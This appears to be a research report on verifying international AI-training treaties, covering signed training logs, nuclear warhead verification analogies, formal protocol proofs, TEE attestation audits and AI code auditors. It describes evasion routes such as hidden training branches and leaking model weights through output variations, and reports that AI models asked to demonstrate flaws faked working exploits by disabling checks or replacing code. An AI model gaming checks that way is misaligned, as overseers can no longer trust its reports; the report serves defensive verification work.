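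*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every training step, using a new key each time. Each record contains the public key for the next. A state that can restore the whole program to an earlier point can still sign a second, different record, since the restored copy has the old key. But anyone who sees both records has proof of a fork, because they are signed with the same key.

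If a TEE's signature counts under the treaty only when the record appears in a witnessed log, the state has to choose one version of checkpoint 501. It can still keep the other version and run that model in secret. To prevent the TEE from continuing an old branch, its program would have to request the latest cosigned head each time it starts, and exit if its saved state is out of date. The request needs a fresh nonce that the witnesses also sign, because the state controls the network and could otherwise supply an old head.

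### When does the state have to publish?

A log head proves that an entry existed by a given time only if someone outside the state's control had received the head by then. A state that keeps its Commitments until the run is over can see how the model turned out and then look for an innocent history that fits it. Proposals for verifying training differ a good deal on this point.

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the trainer builds a hash tree over the data and settings, signs its root, and provides parts of the tree on request. The signature alone doesn't show when the trainer built the tree.

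*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the Prover hands over its data, code and checkpoints for verification after training. The protocol computes the random seed for training from a hash of the dataset instead of relying on an early publication date. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of the dataset changes both. A Prover who later wants to claim a different dataset therefore cannot simply reuse the old checkpoints. The method can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data, because nobody knows the data in advance.

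*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the chip's own firmware create the record. The firmware hashes the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. It then either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts and pauses the chip until the server acknowledges it. The firmware could also record a hash of the data and settings before training starts, although it is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning. The proposal assumes that the state can't return the chip to older firmware.

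Liu and Sharma send each record to a trusted website during training. An attestation program that runs alongside training generates a random nonce for each run. The Verifier registers one attempt per nonce and rejects a run that stops early, so a trainer can't keep retrying until its cheating escapes the random checks. In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent. But the system has only one Verifier. If two inspectorates each ran a website, the state could send each a different run, so they would have to compare records.

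*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest timing. In its design, equipment hashes all traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre and sends the hashes to the Verifier over a dedicated fibre. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy, so both sides can record the time independently. Before the hashes reach the Verifier, the Prover's equipment evens out their timing so that they can't carry hidden messages, and a second splitter lets the Verifier's equipment detect any tampering at this stage. Several inspectorates would each need their own copy from the fibre, or they would again have to compare what they received.

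For a treaty, publishing log heads during training seems clearly better than publishing them afterwards. It even helps with reinforcement learning, since the state could log each batch of data as the model generates it. But frequent heads reveal how fast training is going, so the states might agree to publish one head a day, however many entries it covers.

### Recorded, but not necessarily true or complete

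An inclusion proof under a properly cosigned head establishes that an entry is in the log and has not changed since it was recorded, but the entry can still be false. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired part of a certificate log after a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries of its Merkle tree. The operator couldn't correct them in place because the tree preserves incorrect entries as well as correct ones.

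Inspectors can't use the log to detect training that the state never submitted. The state could copy checkpoint 400, continue training the copy on forbidden data, and log only the compliant branch. Every proof in the log would still be valid. In Certificate Transparency, a signed promise to record a certificate can show that the certificate is missing from the log. No such promise exists for a secret training run, so inspectors have to look for it outside the log.

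Chip inspections are one way to do this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that inspectors in a state with 100,000 chips would have to examine about 771 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days. They would look for a stored hash of weights that no declared run can explain. The figure assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the state's chips and that a hash is stored every ten days on average.

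Traffic records offer another check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the state has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this. These challenges test whether the declared work matches the traffic, but not whether that work was allowed. The taps are meant to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the building, but they don't directly prevent the run itself. Even stopping the results is difficult, because a state can hide data in the small random variations of a model's answers. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

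## How did nuclear warhead verification combine secrecy with trust in the equipment?

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for rival states that must trust the same equipment in a building that only one of them controls. The inspector, who is the Verifier, wants to know whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead of the declared type. The warhead's owner, called the host, is the Prover and must reveal nothing else, because details of the warhead's materials and dimensions could help others build weapons.

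Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, which limited US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. The evidence on warhead verification therefore comes from prototypes, exercises and laboratory tests.

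### Both sides want the last look

An information barrier is a set of devices and procedures that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Certification is how the host gains confidence that the equipment leaks no secrets, and authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that its results are accurate.

Protecting the host's secrets and establishing trust in the equipment each make the other harder. The raw data would help the inspector check whether the device's green light is correct, but the information barrier hides them. The inspector would also like to examine the device in private just before the measurement, but the host could then suspect the inspector of hiding a transmitter in it. If the host is the last to examine it in private, the inspector has to worry about tampering. After the measurement, the device may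 hold secrets, so the inspector cannot take it home.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015, *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*) note that participants in these projects usually expect the host to supply the information barrier. That makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult.

The inspector's main fear is a hidden switch, a feature that makes the device accept a fake warhead. For example, the device might show green for any object after someone presses the calibration button three times. Kouzes and Fuller (2001) warn in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* that functional testing cannot reveal a feature that only a particular trigger activates.

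They consider random selection perhaps the most powerful defence. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, built a procedure around it:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle.
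4. Both sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The host is the last to examine the equipment in private, but it does not know which copy the inspector will use. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector takes one home to dismantle, and dismantling always exposes tampering. The host's best strategy is to alter five copies, which succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector takes three home, the host's best strategy is to alter two, which succeeds 13 per cent of the time. These figures also assume that the inspector continuously guards the chosen copy until the inspection and the other copies until they reach home.

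Philippe and his co-authors suggest reversing the roles by having the inspector supply the barrier and never get it back. The host measures the warheads in the inspector's presence and commits to the results before the inspector sees them. The host then takes the device apart and releases the results only if it finds nothing suspicious. This check is needed because a dishonest device could still use its sequence of passes and fails to answer a different, secret question.

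### What three programmes built

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Its main design, the AVNG, combined a neutron counter with a gamma-ray spectrometer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the AVNG's three yes-or-no tests: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

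In open mode, inspectors could see the raw data from unclassified samples. In secure mode, they saw only the answers, and a separate watchdog circuit cut the power if anyone intruded. The designers gave the measuring equipment no signal indicating the mode, so that it would behave the same way in both.

US laboratories built two prototypes of such systems, in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where no diagnostic information was available. An inspector would have had trouble telling such a fault from a hidden switch. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way channel. Inspectors also had to calibrate the system with unclassified samples that might be very different from the real inventory. Scientists kept working on the AVNG after the initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but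 MacArthur and colleagues regard the project as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which compares an object's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored one. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* acknowledges that the first version, finished in 2001, had a signal analyser outside the protected enclosure and a programmable chip holding data that the software checks did not cover. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a version with one side that handles secrets and another that releases only non-sensitive messages.

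The United Kingdom and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007, according to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the team tested the barrier with cobalt-60 instead of weapons material. Each country built a prototype to the common design. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and British inspectors monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon. The two countries swapped roles in 2010. Joint design gave both sides the same knowledge of the device, but it did not settle who would hold a particular copy last. Philippe and colleagues still listed this as a critical open question in 2015.

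*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

### When every match is correct and the conclusion is false

The AVNG checked attributes, meaning agreed properties such as a minimum mass. The weakness of this approach is that the host knows exactly which fakes will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. For example, a plain 2.1-kilogram lump of plutonium would meet a 2-kilogram threshold.

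Template matching is stricter. It compares each object with a reference item, sometimes called the golden copy, that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector might choose a deployed missile at random and use its warhead as the reference, on the assumption that a state would not deploy fakes.

The comparison then depends on the provenance of that one item. If the host swaps it for a decoy on the way to the measuring site and later presents 100 identical decoys, the device correctly reports 100 matches, and the host keeps 100 warheads. In AI verification, comparing a running model with a Commitment to an approved model fails in the same way if the state substituted another model before the Commitment was made.

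The stored template needs protection too. TRIS electronically stores 16 numbers that describe an object. Glaser and his co-authors instead use 12 numbers punched into a paper card, which a simple reader can process. The numbers take up 288 bits, and the card also holds 208 bits chosen by the host and a 16-bit checksum. The device displays a SHA3-512 hash of all 512 bits as a Commitment. The host's bits prevent the inspector from finding the spectrum by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

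The inspector records the hash when the reference item passes its first measurement and checks it at every later inspection. A matching hash shows that the card is the same one, but the hash would still match if the reference item had been a decoy.

### Comparing warheads without recording an image

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead onto an array of detectors, which would normally record an image much like an X-ray. The host has already exposed the detectors to the negative of that image, so the two exposures add up to a uniform grey.

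The later experiments used bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the detectors need no electronics and keep a running total. Suppose each detector would collect 1,200 bubbles if nothing stood in the beam:

| Detector | Bubbles from the genuine warhead | Preload | Total | Bubbles from a fake | Total with the same preload |
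|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees a total of 1,200 bubbles at every detector and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. The fake is detectable at detector 2, where the excess of 200 bubbles is nearly six times the expected random variation of about 35. A cheating host also risks revealing secrets, because the totals reflect the difference between the fake and the real design.

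The random variation in the bubble counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host set the preload at detector 2 to exactly 800 bubbles, all the variation would come from the 400 bubbles of the second exposure, and the amount of variation would reveal that number. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so the total varies as expected for 1,200 bubbles, whatever the warhead's design.

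### Why the inspector chooses last

If the host knew which detectors the inspector would use for which object, it could prepare a separate negative for the fake. That negative would be 600 at detector 2, so both objects would give 1,200.

The protocol prevents this by having the host prepare all the detectors before the inspector assigns them at random. With one genuine reference and one fake, the host can prepare a negative for each, but the deception works only if the inspector assigns the detectors as the host planned. The inspector swaps them half the time, and detector 2 then shows 400 + 600 = 1,000 for the reference and 600 + 800 = 1,400 for the fake. Five independent rounds reduce the host's chance of escaping detection to 1 in 32. The order matters for the same reason that a state must log its Commitments before the Verifier draws intervals for spot checks.

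Testing many objects at once is more efficient. Philippe and colleagues consider 25 objects, one reference and 26 negatives. A host that hides one fake among the objects has a 96 per cent chance of being caught, because only one of the 26 negatives matches the fake.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated a bound that allows for measurement errors. If there are n objects including the reference, and a mismatched object passes with probability β, the host escapes with probability at most

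1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.19. The host does best by making all nine inspected objects fake, because one lucky assignment then lets them all pass.

The bound assumes that the reference is genuine. Blank detectors behind empty boxes would also show a uniform total of 1,200, so a host that had emptied the reference container could pass every test without preparing any negatives. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, asks how an inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place when the host owns the preload, the measurement and the result. Marleau's answer relies on confirming the reference beforehand and letting the inspector choose the pairings.

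### Testing the idea with metal cubes

Philippe and Goldston's team tested the principle at Princeton with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, seven detectors and a total of about 1,191 bubbles per detector. The p-value is the chance that a genuine object would deviate at least as much:

| Object | p-value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 10^−16 |
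| One steel cube added | Less than 10^−16 |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 × 10^−16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake is a borderline case because a rule that clears 99 per cent of genuine objects would also clear it. Inspectors would need more neutrons or repeated tests to detect it. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but provides little evidence about realistic fakes.

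The protocol also relied on limits to what the inspector could do. Neutrons make the detectors slightly radioactive, and the researchers assumed that the inspector could not measure this radioactivity, since the measurement might reveal the preload. The 2015 paper argues that if the protocol's logic is universally composable, the physical version keeps its properties as long as the basic physical assumptions hold. An inspector who brought in a radiation meter could violate one of these assumptions.

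### Hiding a reading behind a secret foil

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed another method that encrypts the measurement physically. High-energy X-rays pass through the warhead and hit a foil whose composition only the host knows. Isotopes in the foil absorb some of the X-rays and re-emit them at characteristic energies, and a detector counts the re-emitted X-rays. The inspector compares the counts for the reference and the inspected object.

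In a simplified example, a warhead lets through 30 per cent of the relevant X-rays, and the foil alone would give 2,000 counts. The reading is therefore 600. An object that let through 60 per cent, with a foil that gave 1,000 counts, would also produce a reading of 600, so the reading reveals neither value.

By the same arithmetic, if a break in custody allows the host to swap the foil between the two measurements, a fake that lets through 60 per cent will match the genuine warhead. The comparison is then worthless, although both readings are accurate. The foil therefore has to stay under joint seal, even though the inspector is not allowed to analyse it.

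*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reported that the method distinguished stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads with high confidence in realistic measuring times. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a neutron-based version was feasible.

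### What a thousand safe measurements can reveal

A fake might match a warhead from only one side, so inspectors want to measure from several random directions. Each measurement gives a single number, which reveals almost nothing about the shape. But in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) combined 1,030 simulated readings with 1 per cent noise to reconstruct a solid ball and spheres with two and three layers, similar to simple models of a warhead.

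They assumed spherical symmetry and a known centre, and did not model the foil, so they have not broken the full protocol. But in the simplified example above, an unchanged foil would scale every reading by the same factor, so the ratios between readings would still reveal information. A treaty should probably cap the number of measurements per object and foil, unless somebody proves that more are safe.

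The preloaded detectors have a similar problem. The host calculates the negatives from its own radiographs, and any random error in those radiographs affects every negative. At detector 2, a single radiograph would typically be off by about 20 bubbles. An inspector who averaged the totals from 400 genuine warheads would reduce the other variation to less than 2 bubbles, making the error noticeable. The likely size of that error depends on how many neutrons the warhead lets through. The host can make this leak as small as it likes by averaging more radiographs beforehand.

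### Equipment simple enough to take apart

Another approach keeps the information barrier but makes its electronics easier to inspect. Glaser and colleagues ran their punched-card system on a 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Old chips have far fewer parts than modern ones, and the parts are larger, but the inspector still has to check the software.

Kowitt and colleagues removed the software. Their 2026 circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or destroy for testing. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Neutrons of different energies arrive at different times, and the circuit counts them only in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in the first window, but neither of the uranium isotopes tested does so in the second, so the second count exposes a fake made of a material that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

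The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. This result comes from two days on which the neutron source was stable. A foil of undisclosed thickness also provided encryption. The team has not yet tested fakes with the wrong shape, and it leaves authenticating the detector, power supply and cables to future work.

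One proposal for choosing the equipment is that the inspector supplies n copies and the host destroys and examines all but two. The proposal gives the chance of undetected tampering as 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This seems to assume that the inspector needs both surviving copies to be altered. If one altered copy is enough to leak secrets, an inspector who alters just one of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection.

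AI verification can only partly copy this approach, because recomputing a training step takes chips with billions of transistors, whereas counting neutrons takes a few hundred components. Simple hardware could still do small but critical jobs, such as generating the Verifier's random challenges.

### Keeping track between inspections

All these methods compare objects at particular moments, and the host has the warheads the rest of the time. Even a careful chain of custody becomes less reliable with each handover. If each of 20 handovers independently has a 99 per cent chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 82 per cent. Philippe and Goldston's team limited handling of the reference item by letting the host prepare the negatives from other warheads.

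*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a record to cover the gaps. The host publishes a chain of commitments for each warhead, updated as often as several times a day, with zero-knowledge proofs that the entries comply with the treaty. An inspector can later ask to see one warhead's entry and compare it with what is in the storage site. The host cannot rewrite the history after learning which site the inspector will visit, but it can still enter a false location for a warhead that nobody checks. The record also identifies a warhead only by the tag or seal on its container, so a host that can move a seal from a real warhead to a decoy can keep every entry consistent.

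## What can machine-checked analysis establish about a combined protocol?

A machine-checked proof is easier for states to share than an inspection device. Each state can check the proof file on its own computers without trusting the other's mathematicians, whereas nuclear inspectors never found a good way to trust a device that the other side had handled last. But the states still have to agree that the file describes the system they intend to use. Several published analyses were correct but missed an attack because the part that failed was outside the model.

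### Two kinds of tool

In one small attestation protocol, the Verifier sends a random k-bit number n. The chip signs n together with the digest of its code, and the Verifier checks the signature and the digest.

Symbolic tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin treat cryptography as perfect. In their models, only the key holder can produce a signature, and nobody can guess a random number. The attacker can intercept, combine and send messages in any number of sessions, and the tool searches every interleaving of these sessions for one that violates a stated property.

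Computational tools, such as CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt, treat messages as strings of bits and the attacker as a program with limited running time. They check a bound on the attacker's chance of success. In this protocol, the state can load the approved code, have the chip sign q numbers that the state chooses, and then load different code. The attack succeeds if the Verifier sends one of those numbers or if the state forges a signature, which has a small probability ε.

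| Question | Symbolic tool | Computational tool |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chip sign after the Verifier chose n? | Yes | Yes, except with probability at most ε + q/2^k |
| Did the machine at the other end of the connection sign? | Not necessarily, and the tool can display a relay attack | The proof fails |

The symbolic tool gives the same result whether n has 128 bits or 32. With 128 bits, if the state has collected 2^40 reports, q/2^k is 2^−88. With only 32 bits, a chip that signs 1,000 reports per second covers every possible value in about 50 days, which makes the protocol worthless.

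The user has to state each property precisely. For relay attacks on attested TLS, Sardar uses a formula that must hold for every report ev:

Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) → x = y

Here x is the secret of the connection on which the client accepted the report, and y is the secret of the connection on which the server produced it.

A symbolic model must also include the algebra the protocol relies on. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the two sides compute the same secret in different ways, and ProVerif treats the results as different unless the model includes an equation that makes them equal. Leaving out an equation can also hide attacks. State B turned a Commitment to m chips into one to m + 1 by multiplying it by g, and a model without a rule for multiplication would not contain that attack.

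A computational proof can also miss State B's trick, because the trick violates neither hiding nor binding. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) used EasyCrypt to prove the security properties of the same type of Commitment, but left composability for future work.

A failed proof can be hard to interpret. In May 2026, engineers on the TLS mailing list discussed a ProVerif proof that stopped working when Sardar replaced Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM, a key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. One of them, Yaakov Stein, thought the failure must be an artefact of the model. Nathanael Ritz then built a different idealisation of ML-KEM and reported that it behaved as expected. Meanwhile, the chairs had ruled that participants could discuss the results of formal analyses on the list, but not the details of the models. Treaty negotiators would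 need a forum where they could discuss those details.

### What the tools have proved

Formal analysis works best while designers can still change the protocol. Sardar and colleagues built on a model of TLS 1.3 draft 20 that Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi published in 2017, before the standard was final. Models of this kind can also represent weak cryptography. They treat every key exchange in a weak group as producing the same fixed value, which lets the tool look for attacks like Logjam.

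Such results can be narrow. The attestation models of Sardar and colleagues cover only Diffie–Hellman handshakes in which the server alone proves its identity, so a system in which the state's TEE also authenticates the inspectors would need further analysis.

*PRA-TLS* reports a Tamarin analysis of a protocol in which a TEE checks the software that connects to it. Tamarin verified that whenever the TEE starts processing, the Verifier has issued a nonce, the client's machine has produced a report, and both the TEE and the Verifier have checked the report, in the prescribed order. It also found no successful relay attack.

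EasyCrypt has a wider range of uses. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists proofs about signatures, zero-knowledge protocols, electronic voting and UC. *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (2021) covers both proofs and implementations of zero-knowledge protocols, and uses a tool that extracts runnable code from EasyCrypt. Users still have to trust EasyCrypt, the automatic solvers it calls and the extraction tool.

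### Checking composition itself

Machine-checked proofs of UC are rarer. Canetti, Stoughton and Varia introduced EasyUC in 2019 to write them in EasyCrypt. Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti (2024), in *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security*, call mechanising these proofs notoriously difficult and take a different approach, relating UC to a theory of when a compiled program stays secure no matter what hostile code runs alongside it. Earlier work on this connection required the real and ideal worlds to be perfectly indistinguishable, which rules out most practical cryptography. Their version allows small differences, and they used CryptoVerif to prove that parts of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, are UC-secure.

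*UC, Categorically* (Farshim, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) restates the composition theorem using category theory, the mathematics of how things combine. In its diagrams, a protocol is a set of boxes joined by wires, and a designer replaces an ideal component with a real one by swapping its box for another with the same wires.

This requirement exposed small errors in the standard theorem, which required only a one-way match between the entry points of the two components. Suppose an ideal log accepts new entries and also answers requests for consistency proofs, while the real log only accepts entries. Every entry point of the real log has a counterpart in the ideal one, but the rest of the system would call a consistency-proof function that the real log lacks. The corrected theorem requires an exact match, as does a 2025 tutorial by Canetti.

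Farshim and colleagues designed their diagrams so that a computer could check them later, but the proofs in the paper are written for human readers. The proofs cover only a fixed number of parties and sessions, and EasyUC has essentially the same restriction. A treaty could list its sites and sessions in advance, but it would need a new analysis whenever it added a site or session.

### Proofs about attested programs

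Protocol proofs usually leave out the software inside the TEE and the hostile software around it. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, provide a program logic, a set of rules for proving statements about programs, that covers trusted, untrusted and attested code together. In their simplest example, a client asks untrusted code for the result of a computation, which should be 42. The untrusted code starts an isolated program that computes the result and signs it. The proof has three parts:

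1. The isolated program never leaks its signing key and signs only the value 42.
2. Whatever the untrusted code does, it cannot produce a value that passes as the isolated program's output unless that value is 42.
3. The client checks the program's identity and signature, so it accepts only 42.

The second part follows from a general theorem about arbitrary code, so nobody has to analyse the untrusted code. In the running example, the condition could be that the program signs a Commitment only to data that passed the filter.

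Cerisier's computer-checked development runs to about 35,000 lines and also covers two programs that attest to each other and a chain that processes sensor readings. But the proofs concern an abstract machine, where attestation works only between programs on the same computer and a memory location stands in for the sensor. An inspector in another country needs remote attestation, which Cerisier does not yet support.

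Verification projects can also contain errors. Rousseau and colleagues write that one team verified parts of an attestation system called VRASED, and another later found various errors in the first team's approach.

### A correct analysis of the wrong property

The first ProVerif analysis of attested TLS by Sardar and colleagues checked whether a report was intact, recent and tied to the server's temporary key, and whether the client had verified the server's identity. It found the diversion attack but not the relay attack that became CVE-2026-33697. In a relay with a stolen key, the report is intact and recent and contains the right public key. To find the attack, the researchers had to add the property that both ends hold the same connection secret.

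Sardar led both analyses and used the same tool for each. In an abstract for a 2024 talk, Sardar had described attestation during the handshake as "offering high security via formal verification". So a researcher who knows the tool well can still leave out the property that matters.

Leaving out a phase of the protocol has a similar effect. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* added the initialisation phase to a model of attestation on Intel's TDX chips. In the larger model, integrity, freshness and secrecy failed for the set of components that Intel said users had to trust. Models of the attestation protocol alone could not show these failures.

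### An audit without a formal model

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them serious, from 12 weeks of work. One issue was that attestation reports contained nothing to show they were recent, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could reuse its report indefinitely.

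Meta fixed this by adding the client's TLS nonce to each report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the fix as tying each report to one connection, but the later ProVerif analysis found that an attacker can relay a report containing this nonce. The auditors had used no formal methods, but their general advice to use a value derived from the handshake transcript is much closer to a real solution.

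The audit also found two serious flaws that a state relying only on ProVerif would have missed, because the protocol models did not cover them. The system loaded configuration settings after the chip had measured the code, so an insider could make it run a malicious library without changing the attestation report. The client also trusted the version the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's certificate.

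### Verified circuits and unverified code around them

leanMultisig is a proof system whose developers formalised part of it in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found three flaws in its Fiat–Shamir code, which computes the Prover's challenges.

The most serious flaw involved padding. The code processed numbers in groups of four and filled any gap with zeros, so the public inputs (5, 8, 2) and (5, 8, 2, 0) gave the same challenges. According to Singh, a proof for one statement could then pass for the other. The developers now include the number of inputs in the hash, but only where the program calls the padding function, so the same flaw could recur elsewhere in the program.

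Another flaw disabled a check that increases the computation needed for private retries by forcing a Prover to do extra work before each attempt. At the maximum difficulty of 64 bits, an arithmetic overflow made the check accept everything, although a test at 63 bits would have passed.

A verified circuit may still lack a guarantee that a treaty needs. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports that the verification of core parts of SP1 Hypercube covered soundness but not completeness, the property that an honest Prover can always prove a true statement. A valid program containing a certain kind of jump could not be given an acceptable proof. In AI verification, such a bug could make a compliant state look like it is cheating, or give a cheating state an excuse for a missing proof.

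zkSecurity's own tool runs the same program on several proof systems and a reference simulator and looks for disagreements. It has found seven bugs of this general kind, in which a system either could not prove a valid program or executed instructions incorrectly. This kind of testing gives weaker guarantees than a proof, but it can catch mistakes outside the proof's scope.

### AI auditors

AI tools can examine code that nobody has formally modelled. Earlier in 2026, they helped find the flaws in stwo-cairo and Zcash's Orchard circuit. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that zkao, an AI auditor sold by zkSecurity, found a critical flaw in a library for the zero-knowledge virtual machine OpenVM.

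The library checks pairing equations, like the one in a Groth16 verifier. An ordinary check requires an expensive calculation on a number f, so the library let the Prover supply two extra values, c and u, and tested whether

f × u = c^λ

where λ is a fixed exponent. This shortcut is sound only if u belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the library never checked that it did. A cheater could set c = 1 and u = 1/f, which makes both sides equal 1 for any f. If a state had used this library to check Groth16 training proofs inside OpenVM, it could have passed off false ones as valid. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, and the repair needed only three comparisons with zero.

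Two generations of the general-purpose models Claude Opus and Codex had examined the same code first. They rated several of their findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham suggest that the models struggled because secure modules can be insecure in combination, so an agent that reads one module at a time has to record what that module assumes about the others. zkao ran for more than nine and a half hours and returned many findings, which the team skimmed until one stood out.

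People then confirmed the flaw, and OpenVM's maintainers rated it critical and fixed it. A working exploit does not by itself prove that a flaw is real. When the researchers asked models to demonstrate their findings, the models often produced exploits that ran even though the flaws did not exist, for example by disabling checks or replacing parts of the program.

The maintainers' fix is good evidence that this flaw was real, but it is little evidence of how many flaws the tool misses. zkSecurity sells the tool, Singh offers audits, and the stwo-cairo report came from the company whose auditor found the flaw, so all three have a reason to publish their successes. zkSecurity does give detection rates for Circom-Auditor, a free set of instructions for AI coding agents. Agents using it found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when directed to the faulty circuits, but only up to 40 of 56 when they had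 to search whole projects. Searching whole projects is closer to what an inspector would do. Some of the known bugs may also have been in the models' training data.

AI audits are still fast enough to repeat after every software change. Each state should probably run its own, since a state that finds a flaw first may prefer to keep it secret.

### Questions for a Verifier

Before relying on a machine-checked claim, a Verifier should get a list of every assumption in the proof and compare it with the parts of the installed system. In the running example, it should include the setup parameters, the code that computes challenges, the TEE's startup and configuration files, and the log. Separate proofs for these parts are not enough unless another proof covers how they exchange data.

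The attacker in the model should have at least the powers of the inspected state, which owns the building, controls the network and can restart machines. If the proof assumes that a key never leaves the TEE, the Verifier should ask for a second analysis in which the key leaks.

The properties should be written in ordinary language as well as in the tool's notation. A statement such as "whenever the Verifier accepts, the chip has signed" is true of a model in which the Verifier never accepts anything, so the analysis must also show that an honest run succeeds. The Verifier can then add a known flaw to the model and check whether the tool finds it. This is easy with the published models of Sardar and colleagues, where changing a single parameter switches between the vulnerable designs and the proposed repair.

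The Verifier needs evidence that the model matches the code in use. If a tool generated the code from the proof, both states can generate it again and compare the results. Otherwise, specialists from both states have to compare the model with the source code line by line, build the software themselves, and check that its digest matches the one in the attestation report.

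## What does the whole system depend on, and where would a cheating state look first?

Some assumptions support only one part of a verification system, while others support several parts at once. Suppose the running example uses SHA-256 Commitments, Plonk proofs, and elliptic-curve signatures for both the chips and the log:

| Assumption | Commitments | Training proofs | TEE attestation | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
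| Nobody can find two inputs with the same digest (**shared**) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Verifier's software is correct (**shared**) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certain elliptic-curve problems are hard (**shared**) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hash that computes challenges behaves like a random oracle | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least one setup participant destroyed its secret | No | Yes | No | No |
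| The circuit contains every necessary check | No | Yes | No | No |
| The chip maker is honest and protects its keys | No | No | Yes | No |
| The state cannot extract the chip's signing key | No | No | Yes | No |
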